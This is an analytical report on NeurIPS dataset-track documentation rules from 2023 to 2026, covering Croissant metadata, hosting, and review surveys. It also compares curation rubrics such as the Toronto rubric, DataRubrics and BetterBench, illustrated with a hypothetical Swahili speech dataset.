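Wu and colleagues recommended that NeurIPS collect licences and links in one structured format. The track was already moving towards this in 2024, when it encouraged authors to supply a Croissant file. Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues, who ran the track in 2025, report in *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks: Raising the Bar for Dataset Submissions* (2025) that the software was immature and many authors found the work burdensome. They made the file compulsory in 2025 because Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and Dataverse could now generate it. Authors also had to put their data on a repository of this kind or on another host that ensured long-term access.

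The chairs argued mainly that reviewers had no reliable way to check a dataset against good practice, so they judged inconsistently and might overlook valuable work. With a standard file, software could do the routine checks and reviewers could load the data in a standard way.

The track also had far more papers to handle. NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) reports 987 submissions in 2023, 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025. In 2024 the track accepted 25.3% of papers, or about 460, which made it considerably more selective than in 2021 and close to the main track's 25.8%. Submissions grew by only 10% in 2025, the year the new requirements arrived, and the chairs took this as a sign that the track was settling down. The extra work may have deterred some authors, but these totals cannot show whether it did.

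A metadata file does not help much in choosing between two well-documented datasets. The 2025 chairs observed that reviewers seldom find a dataset "technically incorrect", as they might a proof, and that they disagree about what a dataset is worth. Scores were therefore high and close together. To separate the papers, senior area chairs ranked their assigned papers and had to argue in writing for any they ranked below the track's average score of 4.25. NeurIPS hoped to describe impact and scientific relevance better for reviewers in future years.

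### Results of the 2025 round

In December 2025, NeurIPS published an account of how the new rules had worked. The clearest change was in where authors put their data. More than 80% of accepted papers used Hugging Face, Kaggle, Dataverse or OpenML, another 13% used a site of their own, and the rest used smaller repositories such as Zenodo. In the papers that Wu and colleagues examined, Hugging Face and Kaggle together accounted for only about 12%. Some authors would have moved to Hugging Face anyway because it had become more popular, but such a large shift was probably partly due to the rule.

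Most accepted papers had the required Croissant metadata, but there were gaps in the initial submissions:

| Missing information | Share |
|---|---|
| Licence | 11.9% |
| Description | 4.9% |
| Web address | 3.5% |
| Name | Under 1% |

The platforms can create a name and an address automatically, but someone has to choose a licence. The share without a licence is close to what Wu and colleagues found for the early years, though the figures are not really comparable. Wu and colleagues searched everywhere for a licence in published papers, while NeurIPS checked one field of a file that authors could still correct. NeurIPS did not report how many authors corrected the file.

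Very few authors filled in the RAI fields, which were optional in 2025, although most completed the compulsory part of the same file. This suggests that authors do what the venue requires and little more. However, the optional fields were also the ones that platforms leave for authors to fill in themselves, so authors may have skipped them because of the extra writing rather than because they were optional. NeurIPS described the low uptake as a gap between the available standards and authors' practice, and called for clearer instructions, more help from the platforms and more extensive checks at submission.

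The track also surveyed authors and reviewers after announcing its decisions. The answers from 851 authors were mostly favourable:

- 82% had no trouble with hosting, and 16% had difficulties. The usual causes were datasets of a terabyte or more, limits on how fast they could use a platform, and sites that became unreliable close to the deadline. Automatic Croissant files sometimes failed for complex datasets.
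- 63% considered the hosting and metadata rules effective in raising quality, and 16% were neutral.
- 58% agreed that the new requirements had made reviews fairer or more thorough, 15% saw little effect, and 25% thought the reviews needed improvement. Complaints included reviewers who barely took part in the rebuttal, feedback written by AI, and too much interest in new methods compared with practical value.

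Of the 155 reviewers who answered, 77% found the data easy to access, while about 10% had problems such as broken links and very large files. The automated metadata reports were new that year, and 69% found them useful, though several reviewers wanted them shorter. Seventy percent found that the compliance checklist helped them work more efficiently. Eleven percent had judged the data from the paper alone.

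The track had 2,680 reviewers, so only about 6% of them answered. NeurIPS did not report how many authors it had asked, or how many of those who replied had their papers accepted. Authors who already know the decision may well judge the reviews by it. There was also no comparison group working under the old rules. In the same year, NeurIPS introduced a new scoring system and a campaign against late and careless reviews, and anyone who found the process fairer could have been responding to either of these. The survey shows that most authors who replied did not find the data requirements a great burden, but it cannot show that the requirements improved reviewing.

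The survey is better evidence that certain problems exist. About 17 reviewers admitted that they had not opened the data, and they had little reason to invent this. The true share is probably higher than 11%, because conscientious reviewers are more likely to answer a survey. Reviewers who did open the data may not have inspected it carefully. Someone could play three recordings from Nairobi in the Swahili dataset and truthfully report having inspected it. The hosting requirement had removed most of the technical obstacles, but reviewers still needed the time and inclination to listen.

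### What changed by 2026

In 2026 the track made the RAI fields compulsory and changed its name from Datasets and Benchmarks to Evaluations and Datasets. By then its rules differed in several ways from those of three years earlier:

| Subject | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | A separate PDF, with a template such as a datasheet recommended | Eight RAI fields in the Croissant file |
| Metadata | Structured metadata on the dataset's web page | A valid Croissant file, uploaded with the paper |
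| Hosting | Any platform, with a maintenance plan | Four preferred platforms, or another that keeps the data available |
| Deadline for documentation | A week after the paper | The same day as the paper |
| Public release | In special cases, up to a year after the submission deadline | By the camera-ready deadline |
| Authors' names | Visible to reviewers, unless the authors chose otherwise | Hidden, unless anonymity is not feasible |

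Most of the changes made the rules stricter or easier to check, but authors no longer have to submit a maintenance plan. A good platform will keep the Swahili files online, but someone still has to correct the Mombasa transcripts and respond to any speaker who wants to withdraw.

Authors must also finish their data earlier, because NeurIPS (2026) does not count datasets as supplementary material and requires them in final form when the paper is due. If the data later changes in a way that invalidates the reviews, the conference can remove the paper. The Swahili team could probably correct a spelling mistake in the metadata, but replacing its 500 test recordings after reviewers had seen the results would be a serious risk. The team could still keep everything private during review, because Dataverse and Kaggle offer preview links that only people with the address can open.

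The rules apply only to submissions that introduce new data. A paper that tests models on an existing public dataset does not need a Croissant file for it. Authors whose main contribution is a new method can also introduce a dataset in the main track, where Croissant is optional. NeurIPS lets authors choose the track and advises them to base the choice on how they want the paper reviewed.

### From submission to decision

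After the 2026 deadline, the organisers desk-rejected submissions that clearly lacked a valid Croissant file, but warned reviewers that they might have missed some. For the rest, software produced a report from each Croissant file and posted it next to the paper on OpenReview, the website NeurIPS uses for peer review. The report covered whether the links worked, whether the hosting platform was valid, and whether the core and RAI fields were present.

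NeurIPS then asked reviewers to use "proportional judgment" in deciding how much any gaps mattered. Confusing wording about how the Swahili team cleaned its recordings could be addressed in the rebuttal, while missing RAI information on speakers' health was for the area chair to handle. NeurIPS could still desk-reject the paper at this stage if a field was empty or contained only filler such as "to be added".

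This approach avoids rejecting months of work over a formatting error, but reviewers may disagree about whether an omission is minor or serious. An entry such as "None known" under biases is particularly hard to judge because it is neither empty nor obviously filler, and only a reviewer who suspects a bias can object to it.

For a paper whose main contribution is a dataset, NeurIPS lists five mandatory checks. Reviewers read the automated report and confirm that the Croissant file is valid, that the RAI metadata is complete, that they can get the data without asking the authors personally, and that the paper is anonymous or has a good reason not to be. The checks do not include opening the data and examining some of it, even though some reviewers had skipped this in 2025. In its guidelines, NeurIPS also asks reviewers to scrutinise how the authors collected and curated the data, but reviewers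 can do this from the paper alone.

To make inspection easier, the NeurIPS (2026) call for papers requires researchers who submit datasets larger than 4 GB to provide a small sample and explain how they chose it. This saves reviewers a long download, but the researchers control what reviewers see. If the Swahili team had far more data and took its sample from the first day of recording, reviewers might hear only recordings from Nairobi. A random selection from each city would be fairer, and the explanation at least lets reviewers tell which method the team used.

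### Restricted data and anonymity

Some data is too sensitive to publish openly. NeurIPS allows gated access, where users must register or prove they are qualified, if this serves the public good. The access procedure must be open to much of the public, respond quickly and last for many years. Its model is PhysioNet, a repository of medical data where users first learn how to handle data about people. Authors cannot use gated access simply to keep control of their data, and NeurIPS can desk-reject papers that misuse it.

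These conditions have hardly changed since 2023. They exclude a common arrangement in which researchers write to a professor who decides case by case. If the Swahili recordings came from a clinic, the team would need a repository with an established access procedure, which a small project might struggle to find. Gated access could also reveal the reviewers' names to the authors, so NeurIPS suggests that authors create an account with access to the data and give reviewers the login.

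A team can also keep a private test set, so that nobody can train a model on the answers, and describe it in the paper. But the public part of the benchmark has to be the main contribution and meet all the usual requirements.

NeurIPS also made double-blind review the default in 2026, because the track now covers much more than datasets. Authors can choose single-blind review, in which reviewers see the authors' names, if scientific or ethical reasons prevent them from anonymising their dataset. Papers on new benchmarks or evaluation methods must go through double-blind review.

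Thorough documentation can make anonymous review difficult by identifying the team behind a dataset. The Swahili team's data is in a university repository, and its consent form names the university. The team could put an anonymous copy on Hugging Face for the review, but reviewers could not then check which ethics board had approved the project. It could instead choose single-blind review, but the university's reputation might influence reviewers. Teams from little-known institutions benefit most from anonymity but may also find it hardest to maintain two copies.

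### No language models for reviewers

The track's reviewers may not use language models or AI agents at any point in the review. NeurIPS forbids them because submissions are confidential and because researchers are still working out how to use such tools well in peer review. In a 2026 experiment, the main track gave some reviewers access to approved models, but the dataset track did not take part. If a reviewer seriously breaks the rule, the organisers may desk-reject the reviewer's own papers.

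The ban addresses authors' 2025 complaints about AI-written feedback, but it also makes large datasets harder to review. A reviewer who does not read Swahili cannot ask a model to translate 50 transcripts, and reviewers cannot use one to search thousands of records for names and telephone numbers that the authors claim to have removed. Confidentiality is also less of a concern if the data is already public.

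Authors may use language models to write, but they are responsible for the accuracy of the text and must disclose any use that is an important or unusual part of their method. A team could therefore have a model draft polished answers for all eight RAI fields, which reviewers would have to check by hand.

### Stating what a dataset is for

The track's new name reflects a change in what it expects of a dataset. NeurIPS (2026) announced that authors must now state which claims about AI systems their data can support, under what assumptions, and with what limitations. They cannot just release a large collection and leave others to find a use for it. NeurIPS still welcomes training data, but it expects authors to show that the data improves something measurable, such as accuracy or fairness, and considers a dataset with mere "potential" out of scope.

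The Swahili team might claim that a program with fewer errors on the 500 test recordings will also make fewer errors when people in Nairobi and Mombasa dictate. This assumes that the test transcripts are correct. If 15% of the words in the Mombasa transcripts are wrong, even a perfect program would appear to have an error rate of about 15% on those recordings, and the test could not reliably show which of two good programs was better on Mombasa speech. The team would have to correct the transcripts or limit its claim to Nairobi.

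Requiring a team to name the claim can thus expose a fault that the team might otherwise have listed as a minor limitation. It also makes the track a little less like an archive, which often keeps material without knowing what people will want it for. A linguist might use the Swahili recordings in 20 years to study how the language has changed, but under the current rules this would not help the paper get accepted.

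### The 2026 results

Authors received their decisions on 24 September 2026. As of early December, NeurIPS had not published a new survey or any figures on the track's submissions, acceptances or desk rejections for the year. The NeurIPS (2026) newsletter of 8 November covered grants, tutorials and other plans for the conference, which opens in Sydney on 6 December. The account of the 2025 round came out in December 2025, so figures may follow soon. They could show how many authors filled in the RAI fields once this was required, but someone would need to read a sample of the entries to judge their quality.

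## The proposal for a curation rubric and a dedicated documentation reviewer

Bhardwaj and colleagues in Toronto wrote a standard for judging the quality of a dataset's documentation and tested it in two papers published in 2024. In *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens*, they turned ideas from libraries and archives into a rubric, a set of criteria with defined levels, and used it to score 25 NeurIPS datasets. In *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS*, Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues (2024) brought the total to 60 and proposed that the conference recruit reviewers who specialise in documentation. They presented this audit as a spotlight poster at NeurIPS in December 2024.

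### Eighteen elements at two levels

The rubric has 18 elements in five categories. The table includes one minimum requirement from each category as an example.

| Category | Elements | Example of a minimum requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Context, purpose and motivation; requirements | Requirements: how the creators formulated the problem and planned the dataset |
| Ethicality and reflexivity | Ethicality; domain knowledge and data practices; context awareness; environmental footprint | Ethicality: why the benefits outweigh the harms, and informed consent if the data is about people |
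| Data pipeline | Collection; processing; annotation | Collection: how and why the creators gathered data from their sources |
| Data quality | Suitability; representativeness; authenticity; reliability; structured documentation | Structured documentation: a datasheet, data statement or similar |
| Data management | Findability; accessibility; interoperability; reusability | Reusability: where the data came from, who collected it and when |

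The examples come from the first paper. Its version of the rubric had a 19th element, integrity, which concerned whether the data was complete and unaltered. The team later dropped it and refined the criteria for 13 elements.

A rater first marks each element pass or fail on the minimum standard. If it passes, the rater then scores it "full", "partial" or "none" on a standard of excellence, which usually requires the creators to explain their choices. For ethicality, for instance, they might describe a method they rejected because it could have harmed someone. Datasheets mostly cover what a dataset contains, and Bhardwaj and colleagues wanted creators to examine their own decisions as well.

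An element meets the minimum standard if the creators discuss it at all. Raters may not fill gaps with guesses or mark an element "not applicable". They also have to note the passage they based each score on, so that others can check it.

### Three scores for the Swahili recordings

Suppose a rater scores the careful Swahili team on three elements, using its datasheet and Croissant file.

| Element | Minimum standard | Standard of excellence |
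|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | Pass. The team names the two cities it aims to cover and gives the number of recordings from each. | Partial. It explains that noise removed more of the Mombasa recordings, but not why it made about twice as many in Nairobi. |
| Context awareness | Fail. It has no positionality statement. | None, because it failed the minimum. |
| Findability | Pass. The dataset has a DOI. | Full. The data and metadata are in a searchable repository. |

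In a positionality statement, researchers disclose the parts of their background and beliefs that may have influenced their work. A list of their universities is not enough. The Swahili team might mention that all its members grew up in Nairobi and had assumed that any Swahili speaker could transcribe coastal speech. This would help a reader understand the errors in the Mombasa transcripts.

The low minimum standard makes it hard to tell careful documentation from vague documentation. A team that wrote only "It covers a diverse range of speakers" might well pass on representativeness too, and a rater could separate the two teams only by using the standard for excellence. The rubric also scores what creators write about their data, not the data itself, so none of these three scores would change if the Swahili team corrected every error in the Mombasa transcripts.

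### How well raters agreed

Three graduate students, none with a background in digital curation, scored the first 25 datasets. They practised on five, then scored 20 more in three rounds while the team revised the rubric and its instructions. The share of scores on which the students disagreed fell from 32% in the practice round to 25%, 23% and finally 7%.

Some of the early disagreements arose because curators and engineers use the same word differently. For RefinedWeb, a huge collection of web text, the three raters gave "none", "partial" and "full" for excellence in reliability. The one who chose "full" pointed to a DOI and a maintenance plan, which suggest that the data will stay available. To a curator, though, data is reliable if it truly represents the facts it records. The Swahili transcripts would be reliable if they matched what people said, even if the website often went down.

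Raters also differed in how closely they looked. Two failed a dataset of brain measurements on interoperability because its creators had not explained how to combine it with other tools, while the third gave it top marks. The files were in CSV, a common table format, but a program can use a table properly only if someone has defined every column.

The audit added a fourth round of five datasets and a final round of 30, in which two raters from a group of four scored each dataset. The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random agreement. Bhardwaj and colleagues report a median ICC of 0.90 in the final round and count 0.75 or higher as excellent.

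This is a good result for such open-ended criteria, but two reviewers at a conference would probably agree less. From the third round on, raters read each other's evaluations, discussed their differences and could change their scores. Disagreement fell most sharply in that third round, from 23% to 7%. The first paper acknowledges that a better rubric or more practised raters could explain the improvement, and the discussion is a third possible cause. Scores from before any discussion would better show how much strangers would agree.

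The ICC of 0.90 is also for the average of two raters' scores. The equivalent figure for a single rater is 0.90 / (2 − 0.90), or about 0.82. Five of the 18 elements had the same result for every dataset in the final round, which made agreement on them easy.

### What the audit found

The team selected at random from the NeurIPS dataset track papers that introduced a dataset. The final round had ten datasets from each year from 2021 to 2023. The pass rates below come from only these 30 of the 60 datasets.

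The best-documented dataset met 86% of the minimum requirements and the worst met 39%, or about 15.5 and 7 of the 18 elements. (The half comes from averaging two raters' scores.) The standard of excellence was much harder to meet. The best dataset received "full" on half the elements, and two datasets received it on none.

Every dataset passed on purpose, suitability and reliability, and 93% of scores for collection, processing and annotation were passes. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that authors write most about subjects close to the modelling work, which they would have to cover in any paper. Authors did worse when they had to give reasons or evidence. On ethicality, for example, fewer than 20% achieved even a partial score for excellence. Some authors described the videos they had taken screen captures from, which was enough to pass on reliability, but gave nobody else a way to check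 the videos.

The first paper also examines the datasheets and checklists that came with its 25 datasets. Six datasets had neither. The creators of a set of programming puzzles answered "GitHub" to the datasheet questions about whether they would update the data and about a DOI. Another team removed the question about unsuitable uses from its datasheet. A third team claimed in its checklist that the paper discussed limitations and negative social impacts, but the raters found no such discussion. To notice this last problem, a person, or perhaps a language model, would have to compare the form with the paper.

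### Two elements that no dataset passed

None of the 30 datasets passed on context awareness or environmental footprint. This could mean that all the authors were at fault or that the standard was unreasonable.

The standard for context awareness became stricter between the papers. In the first version, authors could pass with a positionality statement "or similar reflection" on their social, political and historical context. Raters passed *American Stories*, a collection of old US newspapers, because its creators warned that the articles contained their writers' biases and factual errors, although they gave no positionality statement. The later version, which Bhardwaj and colleagues printed on their poster, requires at least a positionality statement. *American Stories* would fail under that wording, so a pass rate of zero does not mean that no authors thought about context.

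To pass the rubric's environmental footprint element, authors must measure the impact of making their dataset. This is reasonable for very large collections, and several datasets in the sample had billions of entries. It is less useful for the Swahili team, which would have to estimate the electricity used by a few laptops. A threshold based on the amount of computing would exempt such projects, but the rubric has none, and raters cannot mark the element "not applicable".

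Neither practice is among the NeurIPS requirements that Bhardwaj and colleagues list for those years, so the zeros are better evidence of the field's customs than of carelessness by particular authors. The zeros also lower every score. Without these two elements, the best dataset would have met about 97% of the minimum requirements and the worst 44%.

### Lower scores in later years

NeurIPS added requirements between 2021 and 2023, yet scores fell.

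| Year of publication | Median share of minimum requirements met | Equivalent number of elements (of 18) | Median share of elements rated "full" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 78% | 14 | 29% |
| 2022 | 67% | 12 | 25% |
| 2023 | 61% | 11 | 13% |

The two disputed elements cannot explain the fall, because every dataset failed them in all three years. But ten datasets a year are too few to establish a trend. The share with structured documentation, such as a datasheet, fell from 80% in 2021 to 50% in 2023, which would be eight datasets and then five. If the underlying rate had not changed, chance would produce a fall at least this large about 17% of the time.

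The mix of papers may also have changed, since the track accepted nearly twice as many papers in 2023 (322) as in 2021. Bhardwaj and colleagues did not classify the datasets by type, so they could not check whether later years had more of the kinds that authors tend to document poorly. They conclude only that they found no evidence of improvement.

Larger audits of the same years used different measures, so they cannot confirm the scores. Wu and colleagues found no steady rise or fall in the use of datasheets, and *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* combines the three years. The audits give little reason to think that documentation got worse and no sign that the new rules improved it.

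This is less surprising because the new rules mostly concerned file formats, long-term preservation, metadata and permanent identifiers, which affect the four data management elements. Authors could comply with all the rules without adding anything about consent or annotation.

### A reviewer for documentation

Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that creators use the rubric while making a dataset and that reviewers use it afterwards. At the time, the track's review form had a single question on whether authors had given enough detail on collection, organisation, availability, maintenance and ethical use. The rubric would split that question into separate judgements, each with its own criteria.

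The proposal includes a new role, the dataset documentation reviewer, because the work is intensive and takes skills that most reviewers don't have. At first, these reviewers would see only flagged papers, as ethics reviewers do. Later they might join the core reviewing team. Their findings would inform the decision on acceptance, because a poorly documented dataset is hard to reuse and work based on it is hard to reproduce.

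A dedicated reviewer who has scored 20 datasets will notice when a datasheet doesn't explain why recordings were rejected, whereas a speech researcher may never have looked for an explanation. A reviewer who assesses only the documentation is also not distracted by an exciting result. Recruiting enough reviewers might be possible, since the Toronto raters learned the rubric without prior training in curation. But they had a practice round, a detailed guide and regular feedback, and the first paper lists the need for training as a limitation.

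If documentation reviewers see only the papers that ordinary reviewers flag, ordinary reviewers will have to notice the problems that the new role is meant to catch. The careless Swahili team's experiment was sound, so the reviewers might have had no reason to flag the paper. Also sending documentation reviewers a random selection of papers would reduce this problem and show how much ordinary reviewers were missing.

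A documentation reviewer who followed the rubric would not listen to the recordings either, because raters are instructed to rely on explicit documentation and not to assess the technical work. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that documentation can simplify what happened, and that scoring it can turn into box-ticking. Someone would still have to compare a sample of transcripts with the audio.

The first paper suggests that, since raters with different expertise will disagree, the rubric could produce questions and recommendations instead of scores. This would suit peer review well, because a question like "Why did you make twice as many recordings in Nairobi?" is more useful to the Swahili team than a rating of "partial", and the team could answer it in the rebuttal. But an area chair cannot compare hundreds of papers by their lists of questions, so a conference that wanted to rank documentation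 would still need scores.

### Randomness in acceptance decisions

Bhardwaj and colleagues also argue that the rubric would make reviewing more consistent. They cite two NeurIPS experiments that compared the decisions of different committees. According to the first, in 2014, only about half of the accepted papers would have been the same if another committee had chosen them. The second, in 2021, had a similar result, though the conference was about ten times larger.

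Their claim is limited to consistency "in terms of dataset documentation", which is plausible. Two reviewers with the same 18 criteria should agree more than two who each decide what "sufficient detail" means. It is much less clear that the rubric would make acceptance decisions less random, because reviewers also disagree about whether a dataset is important, original or useful, and the rubric does not help with any of these.

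Suppose two committees review the same 100 dataset papers and disagree on 25. If documentation caused only four of those disagreements, perfect agreement about documentation would still leave 21. It would prevent more disagreements if documentation often decided the outcome, but neither experiment measured how often it does, and the 2014 experiment took place seven years before the dataset track existed.

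Greater consistency would not necessarily mean better decisions. A rule to reject every paper without a positionality statement would be perfectly consistent, but it would have excluded all 30 datasets in the final round. To test the proposal properly, NeurIPS could have two committees review the same dataset papers, provide documentation reviews for a random half of the papers, and compare how often the committees disagreed in each half.

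### The cost in reviewers' time

Scoring a dataset took between 35 minutes and two hours, and averaged about an hour in the later rounds. The dataset track received 1,995 submissions in 2025. With two readers for each, as in the final round of the audit, and an hour per reading, documentation review would take about 3,990 hours. The conference would need this work done in about four weeks, which would require about 25 people working full-time or 800 volunteers reviewing five papers each.

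That total is an upper bound on the number of papers documentation reviewers would see, because some submissions do not introduce a dataset. NeurIPS reports that 84% of accepted papers in 2025 introduced one, and the share among all submissions may have been similar. The track accepted 497 papers that year, according to Al Attrach and colleagues. The table shows how the workload falls if documentation reviewers see fewer papers.

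| Papers reviewed | Number | Hours with two readers |
|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 1,995 | 3,990 |
| Submissions with a new dataset, if the share is 84% | 1,676 | 3,352 |
| Accepted papers with a new dataset | 417 | 834 |
| A tenth of submissions with a new dataset | 168 | 336 |

An hour per dataset may be an underestimate, though. The average comes from practised raters and may not include their discussions, which may have contributed a good deal to their agreement. New volunteers would also need training every year.

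Dividing the full load among the track's 2,680 reviewers would take each of them only an hour and a half, but it would give ordinary reviewers an extra form to fill in rather than bring in specialists. Reviewing only accepted papers would use experts' time better, because they would not score the documentation of papers rejected for other reasons. Their findings would come too late to inform the first decision, but NeurIPS could make acceptance conditional on correcting serious gaps before the camera-ready deadline. The Swahili team could add a missing explanation at that stage, though it could not go back and ask its speakers for consent.

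### What NeurIPS adopted

NeurIPS has tightened its rules since the proposal, but mainly by using software. Aroyo and colleagues also wanted more consistent reviewing, but they relied on automatic metadata validation instead of specialist reviewers.

| Subject | Proposal by Bhardwaj and colleagues | NeurIPS dataset track by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the documentation | A specialist, at first only for flagged papers | Software for every new dataset, then ordinary reviewers |
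| Criteria | 18 elements at two levels | A valid Croissant file with eight responsible AI fields |
| Background of the creators | A positionality statement | Not among the eight fields |
| Environmental footprint | A measured figure | Not among the eight fields |
| Finding the data later | A permanent identifier for the metadata, in a searchable repository | Four preferred platforms, or another that keeps the data available |
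| Effect on the decision | The findings advise acceptance | Possible desk rejection for missing metadata; reviewers weigh lesser gaps |

The NeurIPS approach covers far more papers for much less effort, and has a stronger penalty. Al Attrach and colleagues retrieved a Croissant file for 426 of the 497 papers accepted in 2025 (85.7%). Most of the others had no public web address for a dataset, and some of those may not have introduced a dataset. By comparison, only half of the 2023 datasets in the audit had a datasheet or similar document, though platforms can generate much of a Croissant file but not a datasheet.

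The two approaches are closer at the minimum level than they seem. Raters pass an element if the authors discuss it at all, and the NeurIPS validator accepts a required field if it contains anything. Unlike the validator, a rater can find the discussion anywhere in the paper and recognise when it is about something else, but neither check requires a good answer. The approaches differ more in the standard of excellence. Under the rubric, a rater asks whether the Swahili team explained its choices, while NeurIPS defines no levels and leaves such questions to reviewers' judgement.

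Authors who follow the hosting rules could still fail parts of the rubric. A dataset on Hugging Face counts as findable only if it has a permanent identifier such as a DOI, since ordinary web addresses often stop working. Bhardwaj and colleagues published all 60 evaluations on Zenodo, so another team could apply the same criteria to papers from 2025 or 2026 and compare the results. The comparison would show whether authors now explain more about their data or have only moved the same information into a new format. Scoring 30 datasets with two raters each would take about 60 hours, plus training.

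## Scoring data quality with rubrics and language models

A reader of the Swahili team's datasheet would learn how many errors the Mombasa transcripts contain, but would still have to decide whether the transcripts are good enough to publish. In *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, a position paper from June 2025, Genta Indra Winata, David Anugraha and colleagues argue that existing documentation is largely descriptive, and that reviewers need standard, measurable criteria. They also propose that a language model apply the criteria, because the number of submissions is growing faster than reviewers can keep up with.

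Without such criteria, they argue, reviewers fall back on easily visible features such as a dataset's size or number of languages. They mention anecdotes of rejections on these grounds, though a small dataset may be enough for its purpose and a large one may not. The problem is worse when reviewers don't speak the dataset's language. Yes-or-no checklists also hide mixtures, such as labels produced partly by people and partly by a language model.

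### The ten dimensions of DataRubrics

Their rubric is called DataRubrics. The table shows how a scorer might label a paper by the careful Swahili team, assuming the paper mentions written instructions for the annotators.

| Dimension | What the scorer records | The Swahili recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | The kind of data, and whether it came from people or models | Audio from people |
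| Data annotators | Experts, non-experts, an AI model or an automatic process | Multiple human experts |
| Data novelty | New, translated, collated or derived | New data from people |
| Data creation | Whether the paper documents how the team made the dataset | Yes |
| Task utility | How the paper uses the data | Training and evaluation |
| Annotation guidelines | Whether annotators had instructions, scoring rules and examples | Instructions only |
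| Quality assurance | Who or what checked the data | Multiple human experts |
| Human languages | English, another language, two languages or more | One language other than English |
| Non-human languages | Program code, mathematics, DNA and so on | None |
| Code | Whether the code for building the dataset is public | No |

A dataset can have several labels in one dimension. For each label, the scorer gives a reason and cites the supporting section of the paper so that a reviewer can look it up. The scorer must judge only new datasets and not guess beyond what the paper contains.

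Some of the definitions are generous. An "expert" can be a specialist or anyone from the population that the task concerns, so Swahili-speaking students from Nairobi would probably count as experts even on the coastal speech they misheard. Other definitions are harsh, such as the rule that the scorer must record the people who checked the data as non-experts if the paper gives no information about them. The same people doing the same checks could therefore get either label, depending on what the paper reports.

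Most DataRubrics labels only describe the dataset, which is the same fault Winata and colleagues find in datasheets. The labels carry no points, and there is no pass mark. A few are clearly worse than their alternatives, such as having no quality assurance, but nobody would reject a dataset for being in one language. DataRubrics makes descriptions easier to compare and count, but reviewers still do nearly all of the judging.

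### How a model applies the rubric

Winata and colleagues tried the method on papers from machine learning, language, vision and speech conferences. One model identified papers about datasets from their titles and abstracts, and a second converted the PDFs to text. The researchers then gave each paper and the criteria to GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model from 2025, which returned its labels, reasons and references in a fixed format.

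Experts also applied the rubric by hand to 100 submissions to the NeurIPS dataset track from 2022 to 2024, some accepted and some rejected. One expert labelled each paper, and a second reviewed the labels and corrected mistakes.

Accepted and rejected papers had annotation guidelines at similar rates. Winata and colleagues take this as a sign that the track's policy keeps standards up even among rejected papers. It could equally mean that reviewers gave guidelines little weight, or that they cared about the quality of guidelines, which the label does not record. The sample is also small. If the 100 papers had split evenly between accepted and rejected, the study could easily have missed a real gap of 15 percentage points. The finding does suggest that a label for guidelines would not have helped much in predicting these decisions, but the label could still be worth having if reviewers neglected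 the data.

Winata and colleagues also re-examined 100 of the experts' labels on NeurIPS papers with the help of GPT-4.1 mini's output. They judged 26% to be wrong, although a second expert had already checked the labels. Many of the mistakes were about whether people or a model had written the annotations. The researchers conclude that a model could help people make fewer mistakes.

This is a high error rate for specialists using a rubric, and ordinary reviewers in a hurry would probably do no better. The rate applies to labels, so it does not mean that the experts misjudged a quarter of the papers. With 100 labels, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 35%. People who see a model's answer may also be inclined to agree with it. The figure also does not show that the model was more accurate than the experts, since its labels contained similar confusions.

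### Tests with newer models

As of June 2026, the project's website still cited only the 2025 preprint, and nobody seems to have published a test of DataRubrics with a 2026 model. The nearest substitute is Kunilovskaya and colleagues' study of annotation reporting, whose 26 questions overlap with several of DataRubrics' ten dimensions. In that study, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the researchers' settled answers about as often as two people matched each other, and more often than the full-sized GPT-4.1, which matched them 75.2% of the time. In a like-for-like comparison with people, Gemini agreed with individual annotators' original answers 74.8% of the time, about four percentage points less often than the annotators agreed with each other.

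Readers agreed well on facts that papers state outright, such as pay. They agreed less on whether guidelines were available, how expert the annotators were and what quality control was done. These three subjects are among the most important in DataRubrics, and a better model cannot fully solve the problem if the papers are vague.

Running Gemini over 1,995 candidate papers cost €8,300, or about €4 each, compared with roughly €150 each for expert annotation of the 41 papers in the test set. The NeurIPS dataset track also received 1,995 submissions in 2025, so running Gemini over all of them once would cost about as much as a few weeks of a researcher's salary, while applying the Toronto rubric to them would take thousands of hours.

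Kunilovskaya and colleagues nevertheless warn against using their system to rank or criticise individual papers. Errors in both directions partly cancel out in an average over many papers, but that doesn't help an author whose paper the model has misread. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a study of how researchers evaluate generated text, took a sensible precaution by testing a model on 125 papers that people had labelled and reporting its answers only for questions it got right more than 75% of the time. A conference would want a much higher threshold before counting a model's answer against an author.

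### BetterBench: scoring by hand

An older rubric, *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), does produce grades. It scores benchmarks on 46 criteria covering design, implementation, documentation and maintenance. Reuel and colleagues based the criteria on the literature and on interviews with more than 20 people who make, use or regulate AI systems. A benchmark gets 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for mentioning the subject without addressing it, and 0 otherwise. Reuel and colleagues consider an average of 10 reasonably good.

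At least two researchers scored each of 24 benchmarks and then agreed on a final score. They read official websites and code as well as papers. Implementation had the lowest average score, 6.2, and 17 of the 24 benchmarks had no easy way to replicate the original results. Fourteen had no repeated runs or any measure of statistical uncertainty, so a user could not tell a real difference between two models from noise. MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, had the lowest overall score (5.5), while GPQA, a set of hard science questions, scored 11.0. AI companies were reporting results on both without mentioning the difference in quality.

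All criteria have equal weight. If the Swahili team offered its 500 test recordings as a benchmark, adding a contact address could earn as many points as explaining how the test relates to real dictation. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that developers could focus on the easy points, but argue that even this would leave benchmarks better than before. That seems right for a voluntary guide, but if a conference ranked papers by total score, researchers would neglect the difficult criteria in favor of the easy ones.

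Reviewers could not adopt the list unchanged, because one criterion is whether a peer-reviewed venue has already accepted the benchmark's paper. Winata and colleagues object to how BetterBench scores venues, since a dataset from a workshop may be as good as one from a large conference. Reuel and colleagues left out positionality statements, which the Toronto rubric requires, because they did not want to pressure developers to reveal sensitive personal information.

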